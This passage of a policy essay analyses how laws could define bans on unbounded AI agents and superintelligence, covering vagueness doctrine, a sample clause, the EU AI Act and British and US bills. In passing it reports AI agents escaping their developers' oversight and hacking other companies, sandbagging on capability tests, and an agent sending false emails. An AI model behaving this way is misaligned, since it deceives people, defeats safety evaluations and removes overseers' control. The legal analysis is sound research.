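A harder objection is that useful and dangerous abilities may be inseparable. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and says such domains are common. Software is a good example. The essay describes a programming agent that should be able to write and test software but not to plant hidden flaws in it, yet a programmer who can find and repair a subtle flaw knows most of what it takes to plant one.

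In reply, Mateusz points to the uneven abilities of models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Mateusz hoped developers could shape such gaps deliberately, but did not know how long they would last. Progress since then has been discouraging. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which are skills a company would also want in an AI researcher. Constantin reports that the Institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

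Limits outside the model are a better answer. Mateusz describes a deliberately odd scheme in which developers train a scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, an extinct language. A second, weaker AI translates its output into English only if it concerns medical research. The scientist AI might contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but the larger system would not pass it on. As Mateusz acknowledges, such measures work only if the model is not capable enough to get around them, so they still depend on some upper limit. The essay leaves open whether any system can be capable enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence yet limited enough to be safe.

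Others have criticized the wording of ControlAI's plan. At a June 2025 event that the research group Apart Research ran to find weaknesses in the plan, one entry corrected vague definitions and concluded that the policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness". Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the entry. A reviewer praised the entry for raising issues such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging would make an upper limit estimated from tests too low. *Critique of The Narrow Path* calls the ban on unbounded AIs reasonable, but criticizes the ban on AIs that improve other AIs for its fuzzy boundaries.

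Miotti answered doubts about that other ban by saying that every legal definition has edge cases, which courts and further discussion can settle. That works when most cases are clear. The cancer scanner is clearly bounded and GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly unbounded, but many of the agents that businesses use fall between them. The entry at the Apart Research event proposed a broader measure, a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analyzing them catch up. Regulators would then not have to judge each general system's limits, but they would have to decide which systems are general.

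## What a legal definition must do, and where this one fails

Courts can settle edge cases, as Miotti says, but only if a statute's wording already decides most other cases. Legal scholars have worked out what a definition needs to do this, and courts have struck down criminal laws whose definitions fell too far short. A ban on unbounded agents would have trouble meeting this standard.

### Six requirements

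A statute usually sets its scope with a term, such as "AI system", and defines the term elsewhere in the text. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws six requirements for such definitions from EU and US law and from good drafting practice:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive, which means covering cases that the law has no reason to regulate, given its objective.
- It must not be under-inclusive, which means missing cases that it should cover.
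- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a particular case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge, so it should stay close to ordinary language.
- It should be practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only the information people typically have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

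A law with an over-inclusive or imprecise definition may be invalid because it violates higher legal principles such as proportionality. If the definition is impractical to apply or goes out of date, the law is usually valid but bad. These requirements also conflict, since a definition that lists today's programming techniques is precise but may go out of date, and broadening it to make it last longer makes it less precise.

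Schuett found that existing definitions of AI meet these requirements poorly, and advised lawmakers not to use the term to set a law's scope. Many definitions cover harmless game-playing programs. A definition based on achieving goals can also leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. Replacing "intelligence" with "goal" only swaps one hard-to-define word for another, a problem that also faces anyone who wants to regulate open-ended goals.

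*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) adds the useful requirement that each part of a definition should correspond to something people can observe or document. The $500 on the kitchenware shop's prepaid card meets this requirement because the bank has a record of it, but people may not be able to observe or document the ultimate goal of the shop's agent.

### Why criminal penalties raise the standard

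The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have concluded that a criminal law must therefore be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important, and requires criminal laws to be more precise than civil ones. For example, courts have struck down a ban on loitering that defined it as "to remain in any one place with no apparent purpose".

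Disagreement among experts can also defeat a prosecution. One law banned substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs, and a court found the law too vague to apply to one substance because scientists had reached no consensus on whether it was similar. A defendant accused of running an agent with open-ended goals could likewise point to the dispute over whether language models have goals.

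Most vagueness challenges fail. Courts presume that an act of Congress is valid, read it narrowly if that removes the vagueness, and usually ask only whether it is clear enough for the facts of the case. A developer who deliberately gave an agent a bank login and told it to make as much money as possible would have a weak challenge.

The closest warning for a ban on unbounded agents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Under federal law, a felon caught with a gun faced at least 15 years in prison if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit the crime, then decide whether that was risky enough. They had no reliable way to estimate the risk and did not know how much risk was enough. In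 its fifth case on this wording in nine years, the Court struck it down because these two uncertainties together made the law too unpredictable.

The government had argued that the wording could not be hopelessly vague because some crimes were obviously risky. The Court replied that it had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. A few clear cases of unbounded agents would therefore not save a vague ban on them.

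Lawmakers can make a vague law safer by requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind, for instance that a developer knew an agent had no limits. Nobody would then go to prison for an honest mistake about a prepaid card. But the requirement would also protect developers who never check whether their agents have limits. That would give developers a reason not to check, although Mateusz's definition encourages them to.

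EU law requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, forbids punishment without law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that people must be able to foresee what will make them criminally liable, if necessary with the help of earlier court decisions and a lawyer. Gray areas are acceptable if the law is clear in the large majority of cases.

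The Court expects more foresight from professionals. In one case it held that a supermarket manager, with proper advice, should have realized that selling certain products risked prosecution for the unlawful sale of medicines. It would presumably expect at least as much from an AI company. But a lawyer asked about "open-ended goals" would have little basis for advice, because the phrase has no established legal meaning. Article 7 also forbids courts to extend a criminal law by analogy against the accused, so if a ban were too narrow, a judge could not widen it to cover similar systems.

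### A sample clause

The following clause is only an illustration and does not come from any law. A statute might make it a crime to operate

> an AI system that pursues open-ended goals without fixed limits on the resources it may acquire or the actions it may take.

This clause plainly covers the shop's agent as the owner first set it up, but the words "may" and "or" each have two possible meanings. "May" could refer to what the agent is permitted to do or what it is able to do. "Or" could mean that the clause covers only agents that lack both kinds of limit, or that lacking one is enough. *Vagueness as Impossibility* calls a text ambiguous when it has a finite number of possible meanings, and vague when it has no settled meaning. A drafter can fix an ambiguity by choosing a meaning. In the test below, "may" means "is able to", and the table shows both readings of "or".

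The first phrase, "an AI system", covers some systems but not others that do the same job. An old thermostat with a metal strip is not AI, but one that learns when the family comes home might be. A trading program with a fixed rule might fall outside the clause, while one that learned the same rule from data falls inside. We assume that all the programs below count as AI, so that the other phrases get a fair test.

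"Pursues open-ended goals" could mean that the work never ends or that no result is ever good enough. The clause fits the thermostat in the first sense, because its job never ends, although the room can be exactly warm enough on any given day. It also fits a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages for a search engine, because the web keeps growing. It fits the trading program because the program can always make more money. A coding agent with four hours to repair a fault has a goal that ends. If the agent is instead told to make a program run as fast as possible within four hours, no speed is ever enough but the work still stops, so it is unclear whether the clause applies.

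The phrase about resources is harder to apply. Nobody has limited how much gas the thermostat may burn, though the boiler can burn only so much. If such physical maximums count as fixed limits, every agent has one and the clause covers nothing, so the drafter would have to specify that only limits somebody has set for the purpose count. The crawler has no such limit if its storage account expands automatically. The coding agent has a limit on time but perhaps none on computing power, and the clause doesn't specify whether limiting one resource is enough. An agent that maximizes profit with a budget of a billion pounds has a fixed limit on money, but if it spent £500 a month, it would take about 167,000 years to reach that limit.

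The phrase about actions excludes more systems. The thermostat can only switch the heating on and off, the crawler can only fetch and store pages, and the trading program can only buy and sell. The coding agent can run any program it writes, and the billion-pound agent can do whatever a person could arrange over the internet.

Finally, a group of agents might run a business in weekly rounds. One chooses products, one orders them and one sells them. Each has a task that ends on Friday, £1,000 to spend and a short list of possible actions. The last action on the list is to hand over to as many new agents as the next week's work requires. No agent meets the clause's definition, but the business has no end and no fixed limit on its size.

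| System | Open-ended goal? | Fixed limit on resources? | Fixed limit on actions? | Covered if it must lack both limits? | Covered if lacking one is enough? | Does the law aim at it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Only the boiler's capacity | Yes | No | Yes, unless that capacity counts | No |
| Web crawler | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trading program | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, financial rules deal with it |
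| Coding agent with four hours | No | On time only | No | No | No | Yes, if it can get out of its environment |
| Agent with a billion pounds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group of limited agents | Only as a group | Only for each agent | Only for each agent | Only if the group is "an AI system" | Only if the group is "an AI system" | Yes |

If an agent must lack both limits, the clause covers none of the five single systems. If lacking one is enough, it covers three programs that the law has no reason to ban and still misses the coding agent. That omission is serious because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had tasks with an end. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and likewise found official definitions of agentic AI both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

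### What better drafting cannot easily fix

The clause makes prosecutors prove a negative. To show that an agent runs "without fixed limits", they would have to rule out a limit in the harness, the bank contract, the cloud account and anywhere else the defense might point to. Miotti's answer was to make developers show that a limit exists. This works well as a licensing condition. In a criminal trial, however, it conflicts with the presumption of innocence, although the European Court of Human Rights accepts some presumptions of liability as compatible with that principle.

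Goals cause a different problem of proof, because nobody can observe them directly. The law could define an agent's goal as its owner's written instructions, which a court can read, but the owner could then avoid the law by adding a distant end date, such as "until December 31, 2099". If the goal is instead a trained tendency, a court would need expert evidence, and the experts disagree. That evidence might also soon be out of date, because an agent's behavior can drift over a series of tasks.

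A law could name an ability instead of a goal. To regulate AI that matches people at most tasks, Schuett suggests recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This is easier to test than a goal, but taken literally it includes a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

The lack of limits is also a matter of degree. A budget of £500 is clearly a limit, but a budget of a billion pounds hardly restrains a shop. Doubling £500 21 times takes it past a billion, and the agent doesn't obviously become unbounded at any of those steps. Legislatures routinely deal with such cases by choosing a number, as they do for speed limits. But a speed limit applies to one quantity that everybody measures in the same way. For an agent, the legislature would have to choose between money, computing power, copies and time, and then decide how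 to count them, when even the shop's £500 limit could mean three very different things.

If the clause accepts any fixed limit, however large, its drafters don't have to choose a number, but the clause is easy to evade. The owner of the billion-pound agent could add a limit of ten million emails a day and escape both readings of "or". Requiring "meaningful limits" would close this loophole, but then somebody whose agent has £50,000 would no longer know whether it is legal.

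Even a perfect test would describe an agent only at one moment. If an inspector approves the shop's agent on Monday with its prepaid card, and the owner restores the bank login on Tuesday, the clause covers it again, although nobody has changed the model or the harness. A limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, as happened in Anthropic's hacking exercises. Gardhouse and colleagues find a related weakness in the EU's AI Act, which assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

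### Model, system, deployment or group

The owner who restores the agent's bank login has changed neither the model nor the product that came with it. Whether the agent is now a different "system" depends on what the definition counts as part of the system. Lawmakers could regulate the model, the system that contains it, each deployment of that system, or a group of deployments that work together.

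Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of systems and related terms but only 43 of models. They conclude that the capacity to act lies in the system. Osmond and Jego similarly argue that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one that runs in a loop and can change a database has a great deal.

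A rule about models can't determine whether an agent is bounded, because the same model could run behind a harness that adjusts forty prices in a shop or be given the login to the shop's bank account. Models are still attractive to regulate because only a few companies train the most capable ones, while anyone with an account can set up an agent.

Osmond and Jego would regulate the parts that give an agent its freedom, such as permissions, sandboxes and the code that coordinates its work. That is sensible, but they go too far in saying that an agent's purpose is "strictly bound" by its instructions and tools. Regulators should inspect an agent's instructions but not count them as bounds, because the agent can disregard them.

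Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show the problems with regulating only AI models or only the systems built on them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model, a problem that the rule for systems did not fix. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the app had drawn the material out, a cause that a rule covering only models would have missed.

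The sample clause describes properties of a deployment, meaning a particular system with particular accounts, permissions and instructions at a particular time. The deployment is therefore the most accurate unit, but also the hardest to police. There could be millions of deployments, and many of the people responsible would be shopkeepers or others with no engineering background. One company may supply the model, another the harness, and a customer the bank login, so each can reasonably say that setting the missing limit was someone else's job. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem.

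A group of agents has no natural boundary. Because Article 7 bars courts from extending criminal law by analogy to the accused's detriment, a criminal statute would have to mention groups explicitly to cover them. If it covered any set of AI systems that exchange information, it would apply to most large companies. A narrower version could be limited to agents that one person or agent can direct, but it would not cover agents with different owners that fix prices together.

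### Open texture, and rules or standards

Some uncertainty would remain however carefully a legislature chose its words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why using the rule "No vehicles in the park". As Bix (1991) describes Hart's view, legal rules typically have a core of plain meaning, and disputes are often about how far a general word extends beyond it. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car might not be. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that all language has it (Thornton, *Closing In on Open Texture*). The drafters of an old park rule could not have settled whether it applies to delivery drones, which did not exist when they wrote it.

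Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that words alone never decide a case. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) recounts their debate, which began in 1958. Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. It is a truck, but nobody can say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

Fuller's approach would help with the sample clause, but purpose can correct over-inclusion in a criminal statute much more easily than under-inclusion. If the clause's purpose is to stop people from losing control of AI, a judge can sensibly exclude the thermostat and the web crawler. But the judge can't use that purpose to convict the coding agent's operator, because the agent's goal plainly ends and a conviction would extend a criminal law beyond its words.

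Hart's picture also helps explain why the clause works so badly. People knew what a vehicle was before anyone banned vehicles from a park, so that rule began with a large core of clear cases. The core of "without fixed limits" is small. It includes the shop's agent but leaves out most of the agents that worry researchers. Such a small core is hard to reconcile with the European test that a criminal law be clear in the large majority of cases.

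Lawmakers who expect unforeseen cases can choose between a rule and a standard. A rule, such as "Drive no faster than 50 kilometers an hour", settles in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether they did it. For an AI agent, a rule might forbid spending more than £10,000 without a person's approval, and a standard might require limits that suit the risk. The rule gives clear notice, but if it applies to each payment separately, somebody could evade it by making a hundred payments of £9,999. The standard covers that case but gives an honest owner less idea of how to comply.

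A statute can combine them by setting the outer boundary and letting a regulator fill in the details, as Sun and colleagues recommend. The regulator can then change the £10,000 figure without new legislation, but the statute still has to specify what kind of agent it covers.

### Whether "reasonable" and "dangerous" show a way out

Supporters of a ban can fairly say that critics demand more precision from it than from ordinary law. People go to prison for dangerous driving, though no statute lists every dangerous maneuver. The U.S. Supreme Court approved of such laws in *Johnson*, quoting an earlier judgment that often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" a matter of degree.

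The best support for this argument comes from a European Court of Justice (2008) case about pollution from ships. An EU directive required member states to punish discharges caused by "serious negligence" but did not define the term, and critics said that this violated legal certainty. The court upheld the directive, reasoning that negligence applies to countless situations that no legislature could foresee, and that every member state's law already used the concept. It understood serious negligence as a patent breach of a duty of care.

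This reply is convincing for some of the clause's difficulties. A law that required "reasonable limits" would not need a natural cut-off between £500 and a billion pounds, and a nominal limit would not satisfy it. It also would not matter much that a deployment can change, because a court could judge the setup on the day in question. The law also has ways to prove a negative. A police officer doesn't search every licensing office to show that a driver has no license, because the officer can ask the driver to produce one. An operator could similarly be required to produce evidence of an agent's limits.

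The reply is weaker on goals. Courts infer people's intentions from their behavior, but judges and jurors have a lifetime of experience with people and none with a system whose apparent aim can change after it reads a comment in some code. The reply does not help at all in deciding whether the law regulates a model, a system, a deployment or a group, because a court has to know whose limits it is judging before it can ask whether they were reasonable.

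"Reasonable" also works best when courts have established concepts to rely on. The court in the shipping case could use concepts that national courts had long applied, but a court enforcing a ban on unbounded agents would find little settled practice on how a careful person runs an AI agent. Schuett adds that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that leaving a vague term to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem. Judges can try and fail to solve it, as they did in the nine years before *Johnson*.

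A ban on unbounded agents is harder to define because it is supposed to apply before anything goes wrong. Laws that use words like "dangerous" mostly apply to what a person actually did on a particular occasion, and for that reason the Court in *Johnson* distinguished them from the wording it struck down. If the ban depends on what an agent might do, a court has to judge an imagined future, with much the same uncertainty as in *Johnson* about how to measure the risk and how much is too much. The court can look at facts instead if the ban depends on the card, the login and the settings.

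A clause built on those facts might punish anyone who gives an AI system access to money, computers or accounts without taking reasonable care to limit what it can do with them. It would cover the billion-pound agent and the coding agent, but would not punish a careful thermostat owner. Courts would still have to work out what reasonable care means for a new technology. But the clause would apply to a person's conduct, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an agent has open-ended goals or is unbounded.

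## Definitions in current law and recent bills

Osmond and Jego found that official definitions of agentic AI cover both too much and too little. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem because it doesn't define agents, as do recent bills in Britain and the United States, which define superintelligence instead. Each of these texts still has to deal with agents that have no clear limits, although none uses "unbounded" as its central term. The wording of each text determines which of these agents it covers.

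### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after release. The system must also infer from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the system's surroundings. The kitchenware shop's agent fits this definition whether it has the bank login or the prepaid card, and so does the agent that can only adjust forty prices.

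The Act's definition covers implicit objectives, so a system can qualify even if nobody wrote its objective down, and a court doesn't have to decide whether language models have goals. But no duty in the Act depends on whether the objective has an end point. Although the definition also refers to autonomy, the Act's introductory recitals explain this as a degree of independence from human involvement, which concerns supervision rather than limits.

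Many of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system for choosing job applicants is high-risk, for example, while one for pricing saucepans is not. An agent with an open-ended goal fits this scheme poorly. Suppose the shop's agent, which nobody sold as a recruitment tool, decides in its sixth week that it needs a freelancer and ranks the applicants. Under the Act, customers who change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk take on the duties of a provider. But the shop's owner changed nothing and may not know about the applicants. A court would have to decide whether "raise the shop's profit" included hiring from the start.

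Courts will not have to apply the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems for some time. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act comes closer to unboundedness in its rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can also consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The recitals also mention models that copy themselves. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. To fine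 a provider, the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in one of these duties, which is much easier than showing that an agent has no limits. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, and they can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

The Act's definition of an AI system is technology-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on how a system is built, so it covered agents without amendment. Defenders of the Act can fairly say that this makes a separate definition of agents unnecessary. Gardhouse and colleagues needn't deny that the definition covers agents. They object that the Act's duties assume a provider can describe a system's risks before release and that those risks stay much the same afterward. The shop's agent breaks both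 assumptions when it starts ranking applicants. The rules for models fill part of this gap, because they don't depend on a purpose, but they apply to the company that supplied the model, and that company doesn't decide whether a shopkeeper hands over a bank login. The critics have the better argument on this point, because the Act covers agents but often bases its duties on the wrong facts about them.

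The Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its release, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply to the tests behind the July 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

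The exception for real-world testing may not apply, even though the agents hacked real companies. The Act defines such testing as a trial run outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and both developers believed that their environments were closed. Their claim to the exclusion is weaker for any model already on the European market, because testing it no longer happened before release. OpenAI's internal research model fits the exclusion well. This is an awkward result, because the law would apply least to the model's agents while their safeguards were off.

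The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026.

### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, has proposed two definitions of superintelligence with the campaign group ControlAI. The first, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covered any AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an emergency.

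The definition joins its three conditions with "and", so a system has to meet all of them. OpenAI's agents escaped human oversight for days, but they did not upend international stability, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show in advance that a system could do so. The vagueness matters less here than it would in a criminal law, because a minister who misread the definition might close a data center without good reason, but no engineer would go to prison as a result.

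The second definition is in the bill that Sobel presented on September 8, 2026, which does carry prison sentences. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

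This definition is closest to the sense of "unbounded" that concerns effects, out of the four. It doesn't depend on the system's goal, budget or permissions, so it could include a very capable coding agent with a four-hour deadline, which the sample clause missed. Naming the authorities also gives a court something definite to ask about, since a police force can at least describe which attacks it could withstand. But the list omits the people likely to lose control first. OpenAI's agents got around the company's own staff, who are not a "relevant human authority".

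The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own. A program that helped a foreign army defeat British forces would fit it even if soldiers chose every target. The word "can" has the same ambiguity as "may" in the sample clause. A developer might argue that a system in a sealed laboratory can't damage anything, and a prosecutor would answer that its abilities are the same wherever it is.

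Prosecutors could often avoid that argument, because the main offense doesn't require a superintelligent system to exist. It covers activities designed to develop one or to "facilitate" its development. Under the draft, that includes any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The home secretary would have to list these skills, including at least hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.

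The draft covers resources through the skill of acquiring money, which a system has if it can, without meaningful human direction, obtain or control enough money or revenue to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The draft sets no minimum amount. The shop's agent already has the skill, since a few hundred dollars will buy cloud computing or a freelancer's time. On a literal reading, a company that trains its model to run small shops more profitably is facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

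The company could reply that a skill counts only if getting better at it is reasonably regarded as a sign of closeness to superintelligence, and that the home secretary's regulations might describe the skill more narrowly. But it couldn't know how strong the second reply was until the regulations existed. The draft also doesn't define "material improvement" for this offense. It defines the term only for a separate section on safety precautions, as an improvement that an expert would consider meaningful.

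The draft handles human supervision better. It treats a system as exercising a skill "independently" if people are only nominally involved, or if they only provide money or access or carry out the system's directions. An owner who approves whatever appears on the screen would therefore not count as being in control, nor would a freelancer who follows the system's orders.

The draft contains a separate offense of automating AI research. It applies only if an AI system determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Elsewhere the draft requires a person's involvement to be more than nominal, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for this offense, so a laboratory might avoid liability by having an employee sign every plan without reading it.

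Developers who never meant to build superintelligence could still be guilty if they were reckless. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that their work could lead to superintelligence or facilitate it. It would also have to show that they failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have done so. The draft makes the risk much easier to prove by presuming that it is substantial wherever the work has a material connection with a material improvement in a precursor skill. Because failing to consider the risk properly can count as recklessness, developers would gain little by refusing to find out what a system can do, whereas such ignorance could protect them under a law that requires proof of knowledge.

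Under the British draft, a court judging recklessness must consider extra precautions the developer took, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system once it exists, so a good sandbox would not help the defense much. The draft also says that doing the work as part of other research is no defense to a charge of intentional development. A test that the EU's AI Act excludes as research could therefore be a serious crime under the draft.

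ControlAI's text also contains drafting errors that matter in a criminal law. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions applies to "an offence under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) requires the home secretary to review an assessment, and the offense is in section 13(9). Parliament's drafters could easily correct this.

The UK bill to ban superintelligent AI may never pass. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

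### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligent AI on September 3, 2026. They had not yet released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but they published a two-part definition that day in a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under the first part, a system is superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under the second, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government."

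If a ban on superintelligence uses the word "match" in its definition, it also covers AI that is only as good as people. The sponsors seem to have dropped the word from the bill they introduced on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part of the new definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) both use "exceeds".

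That only partly answers the objection about human-level AI, because a court would still have to decide which people to compare the system with. Suppose experts agree on a list of 1,000 tasks, and a model does better than a typical worker on 800 of them but better than the best specialist on only 200. It is superintelligent only by the first comparison. The experts also might not agree on the list. They could count writing software as one task or fifty, and counting it as fifty would give more weight to something current models do well. As in *Johnson*, judges would have neither a reliable measure nor a clear threshold.

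The phrase "can easily be modified" is useful because without it, a developer could evade the definition by making a model slightly worse before an inspection, or by releasing a model that becomes far more capable once somebody adds a scaffold. But how easily a model can be modified depends on what other people know. If a researcher publishes a better prompting method in June, a model that was legal in January may become illegal, although its owner hasn't changed it. The summary also doesn't specify whether an easy modification is one that takes an afternoon or one that takes a week and $100,000. A drafter could fix this by setting a maximum cost and time, though someone would have to keep lowering the limits as modifications became cheaper and faster.

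The second part of the definition, like the British one, is about effects, but on a far larger scale. It doesn't count tasks, so it would include a system that was poor at most human work but able to design and release a lethal virus. It would be hard to prove in court because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, and the prosecution would have to rely on experts' predictions from smaller tests. The September 3 version included "undermining the U.S. government", which would have made the definition much easier to meet, since a program that spread false stories about an election might qualify. Accounts of the introduced bill mention only the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

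The bill also covers systems that have not reached either level. Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had said on September 3 that the ban would include systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The introduced text turned this into a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and would penalize reckless as well as intentional violations. An individual could get up to 20 years in prison.

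The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, the others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Some of these, read literally, cover very simple programs. Poker software deceives people whenever it bluffs. The shop's agent can also deceive people, as the ten thousand false emails showed. An agent that edits its own stored instructions arguably modifies its own functions. The general definition is even wider, because it counts any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor, and that might include a better memory.

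Reason makes a stronger objection based on the sponsors' press release. The sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If that is right, the bill would make the leading companies' current models illegal. The article also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court could treat that as evidence of acceleration, but the bill doesn't specify whether doubling counts as "greatly".

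The sponsors might accept this result, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Stan reports that companies could then build or sell advanced AI under a charter from the department. But if the ban on precursors applied literally, the department might have few advanced systems left to charter.

Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent ban goes too far. Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. How long the measure lasts affects how good its definition has to be. A rough definition may be tolerable for a two-year pause, which ends whether or not anyone has improved the wording, but mistakes in a permanent ban remain in force until Congress amends it.

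The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers reintroduce it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would leave out deception and most of the other broad categories. It would also need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that, as Reason points out, the present bill uses once and never defines. The British draft would be a better starting point, since it lists the kinds of research that count and says how independent the AI has to be, though Casar would need to close its gap for unread approvals.

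### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

An earlier American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came closer to describing an unbounded agent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: the ability to work by itself for long periods in open-ended environments in pursuit of broad objectives; cognitive performance that matches or exceeds that of humans in most domains or tasks; and the potential ability to change its own functions in ways that could get around human control.

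The first characteristic comes closer than anything else in these texts to the sense of "unbounded" that concerns goals, but it describes a broad objective, which is not the same as an endless one. "Handle everything in my life until Friday" is broad but ends on Friday, while "sell as many mixers as possible" is narrow but has no end. The definition also avoids most of the over-inclusion in the Sanders and Casar list, because a system needs all three characteristics and a poker program, for example, has at most one. However, it leaves out the shop's agent and any system that could do enormous harm in a single field.

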